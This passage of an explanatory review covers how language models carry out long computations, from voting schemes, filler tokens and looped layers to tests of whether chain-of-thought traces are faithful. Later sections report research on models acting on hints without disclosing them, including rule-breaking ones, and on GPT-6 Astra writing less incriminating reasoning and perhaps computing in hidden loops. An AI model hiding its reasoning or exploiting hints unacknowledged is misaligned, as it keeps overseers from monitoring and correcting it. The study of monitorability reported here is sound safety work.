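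With one error per 1,000 moves, the chance of completing the whole puzzle would still be about 1 in 10<sup>456</sup>. The program therefore takes a vote on each move, asking repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and, in the worst case, always makes the same mistake otherwise. Three right answers in a row have probability p³, and three wrong ones (1 − p)³. A vote can also end four to one. For any particular order of answers, that has probability p⁴(1 − p) if the right answer wins and p(1 − p)⁴ if the wrong one does, and the ratio is again p³ to (1 − p)³. The same is true of longer votes, so the probability that the right answer wins is

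p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³).

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right, a three-vote lead gives odds of 99³, or 970,299, to 1 in favour of the right answer. A lead of k votes gives odds of 99ᵏ to 1.

| Accuracy of one answer | Odds that the vote is right | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 729 to 1 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 970,299 to 1 | 34% |
| 99.9% | 997 million to 1 | 99.9% |

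The last row roughly matches Meyerson and colleagues' situation. Most votes end after three answers, so this reliability takes about three times as much computation as asking once. Voting on long stretches of moves would require far more, because a long answer is rarely correct throughout. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote on final answers hardly increased the number of steps their models could handle.

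Voting works only if the model does not keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs on 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, particularly when the program tried to repair badly formatted answers. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these repeated errors by discarding badly formatted answers and any that reached 750 tokens. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The method also requires someone to divide the task into small steps and, in this case, to supply the strategy.

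### When writing more does not help

Written steps add little when a task has hardly any sequential structure, as Kurtulush found for mostly factual questions. They can also do harm. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, asking for reasoning first lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 74.4% to 45.7%, but raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score from 62.2% to 85.4%. When answering directly, the models were still allowed 256 tokens for the program, and writing code line by line may itself provide some of the benefit of a scratchpad.

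Extra reasoning can be wasted even when some reasoning is useful. On easy puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet find the solution early and then explore wrong ones. Guo and colleagues encouraged models to reason for longer, which raised accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. In the million-move experiment, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

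Length does not necessarily cause the errors in a long trace, since a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. Repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation job into one of eighty, so a long run is often a result of mistakes.

More text can also make a model lose track of a value it has written down. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time, without reasoning, and number its answers. In 20 runs, it wrote all 8,000 numbers correctly. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, while accuracy on the records themselves showed no clear change. The numbering also went wrong in every run when the added text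 was a list of the codes that had already appeared, which the model needed for another part of the task.

Serval then changed one number in the history to a value 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Writing a value as a token protects it from small internal errors, but also preserves a wrong value just as exactly. When Serval repeated the correct number before every record, the model returned to it within two steps.

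### Current models on long tasks

The best models now make very few errors when the steps are simple and regular. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly added thousand-digit numbers in 19 of 20 trials, which implies about one wrong column in 20,000 if errors are independent. The best models do much worse when each step requires them to find out something new.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, studied tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer and reads the output. They define a task's depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because each depends on what the last one revealed. Many supposedly long tasks were shallow. Of the automatically generated tasks that models could solve, 94% needed at most three turns.

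Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks out of segments that depend on one another. None of the six models they tested passed half of the tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of segments and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. At those rates, they would complete a six-segment task about 46% and 16% of the time, respectively. An agent can correct itself within a segment, but one failed segment ends the run, so the simple formula works fairly well when applied to segments.

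In other tasks, even a single step may be too hard. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how an action changes a simulated environment. With reasoning on, seven leading models from early 2026 gave the correct state 99–100% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 19–25% of the time when it changed something. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classifies models' errors in long data analyses. Forgetting context, using the wrong state and relying on earlier wrong results together made up 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's.

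Newer models also do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, and Claude Fable 5.1's score fell by a similar amount in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra held up much better in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the software around a model can affect how quickly its errors build up.

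## Extra computation that leaves no readable steps

Long traces are slow to write and prone to errors, so researchers have looked for ways to give a model more computation without more text. Extra layers in sequence add serial depth, which lets one result build on another. Extra positions only let the model do more work in parallel, so they alone cannot replace a scratchpad on a task with many dependent steps.

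### Working across a row of dots

Filler tokens are tokens with no relevant content, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used them with questions like "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The dots are the same for every question, but their vectors pass through all the layers and can take in information from the question. One dot's vector could hold 74, for tungsten, and another's 6, for carbon. At the answer position, the model could then retrieve both numbers and add them. Because the dots are already in the prompt, the model processes them all in one pass.

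Filler helps most when a task splits into many small parts that do not depend on each other. Suppose the question is whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. With one dot for each pair of numbers, a transformer could proceed like this:

1. Each dot fetches its two numbers and adds them.
2. Each dot searches the list for another number that brings the total to zero.
3. The answer position checks whether any dot found one.

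A list of 20 numbers needs 190 dots and a list of 100 needs 4,950, but the procedure always takes three stages. Tracking cups through a series of swaps does not split into independent parts this way, because each swap acts on the order the previous swap produced.

The first gains from filler tokens came from specially trained models. As London and Kanade recount in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), Goyal and colleagues pre-trained a transformer with up to 50 "pause" tokens before its responses, and its scores rose on everyday questions and GSM8K word problems. The results were mixed when Goyal and colleagues introduced the pauses only during fine-tuning.

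Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers can learn to solve problems with dots in place of written steps. According to Brauer and colleagues, this worked only if the training also included written traces with steps that the model could carry out in parallel. In a list of pair totals, for example, no total depends on another, so the model can compute each one at a separate dot. If a step needs the result of the previous one, replacing it with a dot uses up further layers.

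### What padding adds in theory

London and Kanade proved that pause tokens can strictly increase what a transformer can compute. Their construction represents a circuit as a row of pause tokens, one for each gate and one for each wire into a gate. Two transformer layers compute each level of the circuit. In the first, each wire token copies the value at the start of its wire. In the second, each gate token adds up the values on its incoming wires, and the feed-forward network turns the sum into a 0 or a 1. A circuit with eight levels and 1,000 gates, each with ten incoming wires, would need 11,000 pause tokens and 16 layers.

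London and Kanade count gates to show that a transformer can do less without pause tokens. A circuit with roughly n<sup>k</sup> gates can simulate a transformer without pauses if the transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits and its vectors grow only with log n. The exponent k is the same for all such transformers. Some problems in AC0 need more than n<sup>k</sup> gates, but a transformer with enough pause tokens can solve them. This proof allows separate weights for each input length. If one simple procedure must generate all the weights, they prove a weaker version for transformers with the same number of layers, which needs slightly more than a polynomial number of pauses.

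The benefit of padding is limited. With a fixed number of layers and polynomially many pause tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0 at fixed precision, and exactly those in TC0 if precision grows with log n. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that the range of problems padded transformers can solve depends mainly on precision and depth, and hardly on the type of attention or the length of the vectors.

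London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers on parity. The models learned it with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. A fixed number of layers is enough to compute parity, but a model with only two may need the extra computation that pause tokens provide.

### From no benefit to a measurable one

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced commercial models' chains of thought with filler dots and found no benefit. Two years later, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found that newer models gained from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues cite his result that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts.

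*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* compared 13 models on 1,000 problems per task, with reasoning switched off. The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows accuracy without and with filler for six of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
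| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic with filler, but its interface does not let researchers insert the filler into its replies, so the figure may reflect which replies the researchers counted. The gains are also small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

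Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped most on small systems of equations, raising DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On sums of two atomic numbers and similar facts, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts when told not to reason in words. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

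### What the models compute over the filler

Brauer and colleagues examined the dots' vectors with the logit lens, which converts a vector from any layer into the token the model would predict if that vector came from the final layer. For sums of two facts, the first fact appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both facts were usually present but the total was missing.

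They then checked whether the answer depends on these vectors. For pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, they copied the stored vectors for 100 dots from one run into the other. Before the copying, the other question's answer ranked 96th among the model's predictions, and afterwards it ranked 11th. In 13% of cases the model gave that answer. On the equations, the copying changed 35% of answers, though only 6% became the other question's answer.

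The equations also show how filler differs from a scratchpad. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in sequence at the answer position, from lower layers to higher ones. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore gave the one-pass computation more positions to work in but no greater depth, as the theory would suggest. A chain of four or five operations fits within DeepSeek V3's layers, so the model could gain a lot from the extra positions alone.

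This explanation does not cover every case. Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question did not help, which is consistent with filler tokens needing to attend to the question. But *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* found that filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication even when it could not attend to anything before it. Those tokens had no access to the problem, so they may have helped by changing positions or attention patterns. The best filler also differed between models and prompts. Lists of animals worked well for Qwen3-235B on one task, and some sequences hurt its multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples but helped when it had ten.

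The same study tested whether filler helps a model follow a second instruction that its text does not reveal. Claude Opus 4.5 had to multiply two numbers but answer "N/A" if the product was odd. It correctly answered "N/A" for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other products did not fall. Checking whether a product is odd takes little computation, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Filler brought no significant gain on harder conditions, such as a remainder of 2 after division by 3. Attempts to strengthen the filler effect in Qwen3-235B by further training also failed. Reinforcement learning changed which filler the model preferred but did not make filler more useful in any lasting way.

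### Keeping serial work out of the text

Other methods keep the sequence of steps but don't write them out as text. The table compares these methods for a 50-layer model by the longest chain of layers before a one-token answer.

| Method | What carries a result forward | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 200 written steps | One token per pass | 10,050 |
| 200 filler tokens | Vectors moving up through the layers | 50 |
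| Training that removes the written steps | Vectors moving up through the layers | 50 |
| 200 vectors fed back as input | One full vector per pass | 10,050 |
| The middle 30 layers run four times | The vectors at every position | 20 + 4 × 30 = 140 |

Deng and colleagues fine-tune a model on full solutions, then gradually delete the written steps as training continues. For 57 + 48 + 96, the text might first contain the running totals 57, 105 and 201, then 105 and 201, and finally only the answer. The finished model answered more than half of the GSM8K problems correctly without writing any steps. In an earlier version of the method, they trained a model to imitate a teacher that wrote out its steps, so that the student would reason across its layers instead of across tokens.

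Nye and colleagues saw no significant benefit when they switched models directly from scratchpads to sums without written steps, which may mean that removing the steps gradually matters. Neither method adds layers to the model. GSM8K problems are short enough to solve within the existing layers, but a calculation with thousands of dependent steps is too long. Gradual removal also needs written solutions to start from.

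Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the number of passes alone and changes what goes from one to the next. Let h<sub>t</sub> be the vector at the end of the text after the last layer. Normally the software picks a token from h<sub>t</sub> and turns that token into the next input vector x<sub>t+1</sub>. With Coconut, it skips the token and sets

x<sub>t+1</sub> = h<sub>t</sub>.

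The serial depth is the same as with written steps, but much more information can pass from one step to the next. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, while a token from Gemma 3's vocabulary carries at most 18. In principle, the model can keep several possible next steps in one vector instead of choosing one.

Reasoning in hidden vectors also loses some advantages of text. The model cannot learn all the steps in parallel, because it must compute each vector from the one before. Small errors in a vector can also carry over into the next step, which doesn't happen with a written digit. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that models learn to reason in words partly because their training data contain so many people doing it, and there is no such record of reasoning in vectors.

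*Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to write its trace in special tokens that have no meaning in any human language. The model learns during training what to use them for. Each token is still a definite choice from a list, so the trace keeps the exactness of written steps. The aim was to shorten traces and reduce the computation needed for each answer.

### Running the same layers again

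A looped transformer gets its extra depth from repetition. If it has a layers before the repeated block, b layers in it and c layers after it, and runs the block r times, the serial depth of one forward pass is

L = a + r × b + c.

Astral Codex Ten gives an example with four layers, where the second and third run three times. The vectors go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the depth is 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8. The model doesn't convert the vectors to tokens between loops, and each loop processes the vectors at all positions, not only the last one.

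In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, one of the best-known looped models, with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first layers turn the text into vectors, and the looped block receives these vectors on every round along with its own previous output. In the first round, random numbers take the place of that output, and the block improves the result with each round. According to a survey of looped models by Claude Fable, included in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Huginn uses an average of 32 loops in training and up to 64 in use. Larger or newer models have fewer loops. Ouro has four, and Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, has two. One group of researchers found that an ordinary looped model with 318 million parameters got worse at between three and six loops and collapsed at nine.

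Looping a transformer's layers helps some tasks much more than others. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory, and a new Transformer* describes an experiment by Frey and colleagues with a 12-layer model of about 200 million parameters, in which each layer could set how many times it repeated. With up to three repetitions, the model scored 22% higher on mathematics than without loops. Its scores on everyday knowledge barely changed, and more loops lowered them slightly.

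Frey and colleagues also compared the looped model with an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation. The looped model did 6.4% better on mathematics with a third of the layers. But a layer that runs three times can hold less knowledge than three separate layers. Adding a memory that the layers could read from improved results on mathematics by a further 4.2% and on everyday knowledge by 2%. The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters, which already have much more room for knowledge.

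Running a layer twice takes about as much computation as running two layers once, so the clearest saving is in memory. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But according to the technical author Sebastian Raschka, two passes gave the best trade-off for Nanbeige 4.2, an open model, while more passes barely improved results and made training much slower.

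Developers can add loops to a model after its ordinary training, as *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) does. The paper points out that extra loops, unlike a longer trace, need not use more memory or take up space in the text. *From Growing to Looping* compares looping with growing a small model by duplicating its middle layers during training. Both techniques seem to teach the model to refine an answer step by step.

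Loops are sometimes no harder to inspect than ordinary layers. Ouro is trained to work with different numbers of loops, so its state after each loop can already be translated into a token. One commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* found that this token was the same after every loop in more than 95% of cases. An observer could concentrate on the few cases where it changes. However, an observer cannot tell from the change why it happened, and many of the changes only affected phrasing.

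### Layers that keep a running record

Hybrid models combine attention with recurrent layers, which update a stored state as they move along the text. A recurrent layer can track the parity of a string of bits without a scratchpad. The state starts at +1 and changes sign at every 1, so it ends at −1 if the number of ones is odd.

Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, studied a task that uses the strengths of both types of layer. The model reads n bits and then a position j, and has to determine whether

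y<sub>j</sub> ⊕ (y<sub>1</sub> ⊕ … ⊕ y<sub>n</sub>) = 1,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For the bits 1 0 1 1 and j = 2, the parity is 1 and the second bit is 0, so the answer is yes. One recurrent layer can find the parity and two attention layers can look up the bit, without any scratchpad.

Neither type of layer can do this efficiently alone. With fixed precision, an attention-only model needs a scratchpad whose length grows as some power of n. A purely recurrent model has to store almost the whole list, because j comes only at the end. If two lists leave it in the same state, it will give the same answers for both at every j, even if it writes a scratchpad afterwards. At most two lists have the same correct answers at every j, a list and its exact opposite, so the model needs at least half as many states as there are lists, which is 2<sup>n−1</sup> states, or n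 − 1 bits of memory.

Qwen3-Next, an open model with 48 layers, and Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, both have this kind of hybrid design. The recurrent layers in Qwen3-Next cannot directly switch a sign, so Steifer's version of the task works around this by giving every bit twice. Steifer's result concerns what the model can express and does not show that training would find this solution. The recurrent layers are also still limited in how much serial computation they can do because, as in state-space models, their updates are simple enough to evaluate largely in parallel.

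### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. "Neuralese" means reasoning in vectors that people cannot read.

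OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny the use of loops. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture later.

OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 has. If it had 120, as Astral Codex Ten supposes for the sake of argument, Astra's vectors would pass through at most 240 layers per token. The blog suggests this might be reassuring because a model with 240 separate layers could do at least as much hidden computation and probably wouldn't have alarmed anyone. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, but OpenAI has not confirmed any number.

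On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The overview does not mention recurrent depth. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decrease to more intelligent models, not to changes in architecture.

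Raschka likewise calls looping a tiny adjustment and doubts that it explains Astra's shorter traces. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese version of Raschka's article, a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to correct. The article adds that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, yet nobody considers Sol less interpretable for using fewer. This is a fair point about length, but it doesn't address Astra's greater control over what it writes. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* suggests that both greater intelligence and recurrent depth shorten the traces. Separating the two effects would require comparing Astra with a similar model without loops.

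Most critics worry about what could follow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and called for an industry standard. A developer could also train a looped model mostly with few loops and raise the number later, which is much easier than adding real layers. Results so far from Ouro, Loopie and Nanbeige suggest that a high number of loops is often not worth the extra computation, but these models are far smaller than OpenAI's.

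In October, Korbak and two other safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote that companies should not make changes that further reduce monitorability while relying on it for safety. The three believe they were dismissed because of their work on this issue. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising safety concerns.

The depth per token may understate how much a looped model can compute in sequence without writing out its steps. Normally, the first loop for a new token reads only the vectors that the first loop stored for earlier tokens. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an option in Huginn that saves memory by letting several loops share the same storage. With ten loops and room for five, the sixth loop overwrites the results of the first. The first loop for the next token then reads the sixth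 loop's results, so a hidden result returns to the start of the block without passing through a written token.

In such a model, the hidden chain could grow by about five loops with every token, or 1,000 loops over 200 tokens, so even a row of dots would add serial depth. No public evidence shows that Astra stores its vectors this way. The post reports that Astra could carry out roughly three times as many steps of hidden arithmetic as any other model tested, which is surprising if its depth is at most twice GPT-4's. But better training or shortcuts could also explain the result, and the post also reports that Astra used statistical shortcuts on an earlier version of the test.

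## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model that can do part of its work without writing it down can also write steps that don't affect its answer. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether the model needs the written steps to get the answer right, whether changing a step changes the answer, and whether the model uses the words in the sense a reader would.

### Five ways to use the same trace

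Suppose a model answers 47 + 38 after writing "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8". The table describes five made-up models that all normally answer 85. In the third column, someone has changed the written carry from 1 to 0, or from 0 to 1, and let the model continue.

| How the model works | Answer without a trace | Answer after the switch | What "carry 1" means to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
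| Adds in one pass and ignores the trace | 85 | 85 | Nothing |
| Can add in one pass, but follows a trace if there is one | 85 | 75 | A carry of 1 |
| Depends on the trace | Wrong | 75 | A carry of 1 |
| Depends on the trace, but rechecks every carry | Wrong | 85 | A carry of 1 |
| Depends on a trace in a private code | Wrong | 75 | No carry |

The model with the private code writes "carry 0" for this sum because it uses 0 to mean there is a carry, like the reversed running totals in the earlier parity example.

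No single test distinguishes all five models. For example, three of them fail when they have no trace, and switching the carry affects neither the model that ignores its trace nor the one that rechecks it.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces averaged four sentences. In one test, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the tested model continued from there.

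In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. After the 24% in its trace was changed to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows five of the eight sets. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the possible positions of the cut or the mistake.

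| Questions | Right without a trace | Right with a trace | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

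The model's answers hardly depended on its trace for easy science questions, which it could answer without one. On logic questions, the trace often changed the answer, even though it raised accuracy by only about one point.

Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact phrasing. But this test would not detect the private code in the example above, because a reworded trace would still contain "carry 0".

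Larger models relied less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, the trace made less difference as the models grew and as the sums became easier. This would be expected if a trace matters most when the problem is too hard for a single pass. Lanham and colleagues caution that they had no independent record of the model's internal reasoning, so their tests can rule out only particular ways a trace might be unfaithful.

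### Which sentences decide the outcome

Today's reasoning models write far longer traces, and some parts affect the answer more than others. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) replaced the beginning, middle or end of traces with text from a model that had not yet been trained for reasoning. Replacing the beginning or end lowered the model's confidence in its original answer, while replacing the middle left it about the same.

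Early mistakes can also be hard to undo. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined 601 traces that ended in a wrong answer and found that early errors usually carried through to the end. However, this sample leaves out traces in which the model corrected an early error and reached the right answer.

Cutting a long trace after each sentence can give a misleading picture. When Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tried it, sentences that carry out calculations seemed to matter most. But once a model has settled on a plan, it may produce the same calculation almost every time, so the plan deserves some of the credit. They therefore removed a sentence, let the model continue from that point 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. For sentence S<sub>i</sub>, they defined its importance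 as

D<sub>KL</sub>[ p(A′ | T<sub>i</sub> ≉ S<sub>i</sub>) ‖ p(A) ],

where A and A′ are the answers with and without the sentence, T<sub>i</sub> is the sentence the model wrote in its place, and D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The condition T<sub>i</sub> ≉ S<sub>i</sub> leaves out replacements that say much the same thing.

The traces came from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model working on ten hard mathematics problems. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack mattered more than calculations. For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three bits, so the answer is 19. On a problem like this, the model has to check the leading digit to get the right answer,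 and the subtraction that follows is routine.

Bogdan and colleagues compared these results with two measures taken inside the model: how much attention a sentence received from later sentences, and how blocking that attention changed the later text. Both measures agreed only loosely with the resampling results, with average correlations of about 0.2. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general finding about planning sentences than for any detailed map of which sentence influenced which.

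### Hints that the trace leaves out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a test that changes the prompt rather than the trace. They added something that favours one answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion or worked examples whose answers are always in the same position. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, these biases systematically influenced the answers, but the traces did not mention them.

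Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025, with six kinds of hint added to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same design with different wording. Each model answers a question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If it switches to that option, the hint has presumably influenced it, and the score is

(switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers).

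In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in 25% of the cases where it relied on one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints acknowledged this in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. Hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of those cases. The rate varied with the hint and the model, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but had almost no relation to model size.

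| What the prompt claims | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

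These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Classifying the same traces another way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.3% to 98.9%. The results show that omissions are common, but they do not give a reliable rate for any one model.

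A reader who sees only the final answer misses much more. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found no clear connection between this gap and the length of the trace. Young describes the gap as suppression, but a final answer normally leaves out most of the working, so the gap alone is not evidence of concealment.

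A model's written reasoning can change its answer without the model mentioning this when it explains the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The thoughts reliably changed the answers, but the models seldom disclosed them. Even Qwen3-235B, one of the models that disclosed more often, mentioned extreme inserted thoughts only 17.9% of the time.

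### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. Suppose a professor's opinion makes a model look for arguments in favour of option B, and those arguments lead it to choose B. The trace has contributed to the answer, although it omits why the model looked for those arguments.

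Researchers ran hint tests on three small models and counted at least 80% of the switched answers as unfaithful. When they replaced each of the traces behind those unfaithful answers with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so some of these traces did affect the answer. They also separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace, and found that even traces that never mentioned the hint carried part of its effect.

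Another of their arguments is weaker. When they sampled many traces for the same question, the chance that at least one would mention the professor rose to nearly 90% with 16 samples for one model, Gemma 3 4B. They take this as a sign that a single trace simply has no room for everything. But if a share q of traces mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k traces does is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>.

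With q = 13% and k = 16, the chance that at least one trace mentions the hint is 89%, but a person reading a single trace would find no mention of it 87% of the time. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks, even by this measure.

A model can score better on hint tests without relying more on its trace. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) followed two small models through reinforcement learning on correct answers. Scores often rose early in training and then levelled off, though this depended on the training data. They link the improvement to less varied output and more attention to the prompt, rather than to greater reliance on the trace.

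### Training on the wrong traces

Researchers can also test whether meaning matters by training models on traces that have nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this with mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Their traces came from A*, a standard search program that always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start to that cell and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The trace lists each cell when the program adds it to its list and again when it has finished with it. Another program can replay the trace and check every step.

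Researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For some models, they paired each maze with the trace from a different maze but kept the correct path as the answer. The table gives the share of correct paths on new mazes of the same kind as in training.

| Training mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
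| Without loops, after reinforcement learning | – | 89.6% | 99.5% |
| With loops | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| With loops, after reinforcement learning | – | 89.1% | 98.5% |

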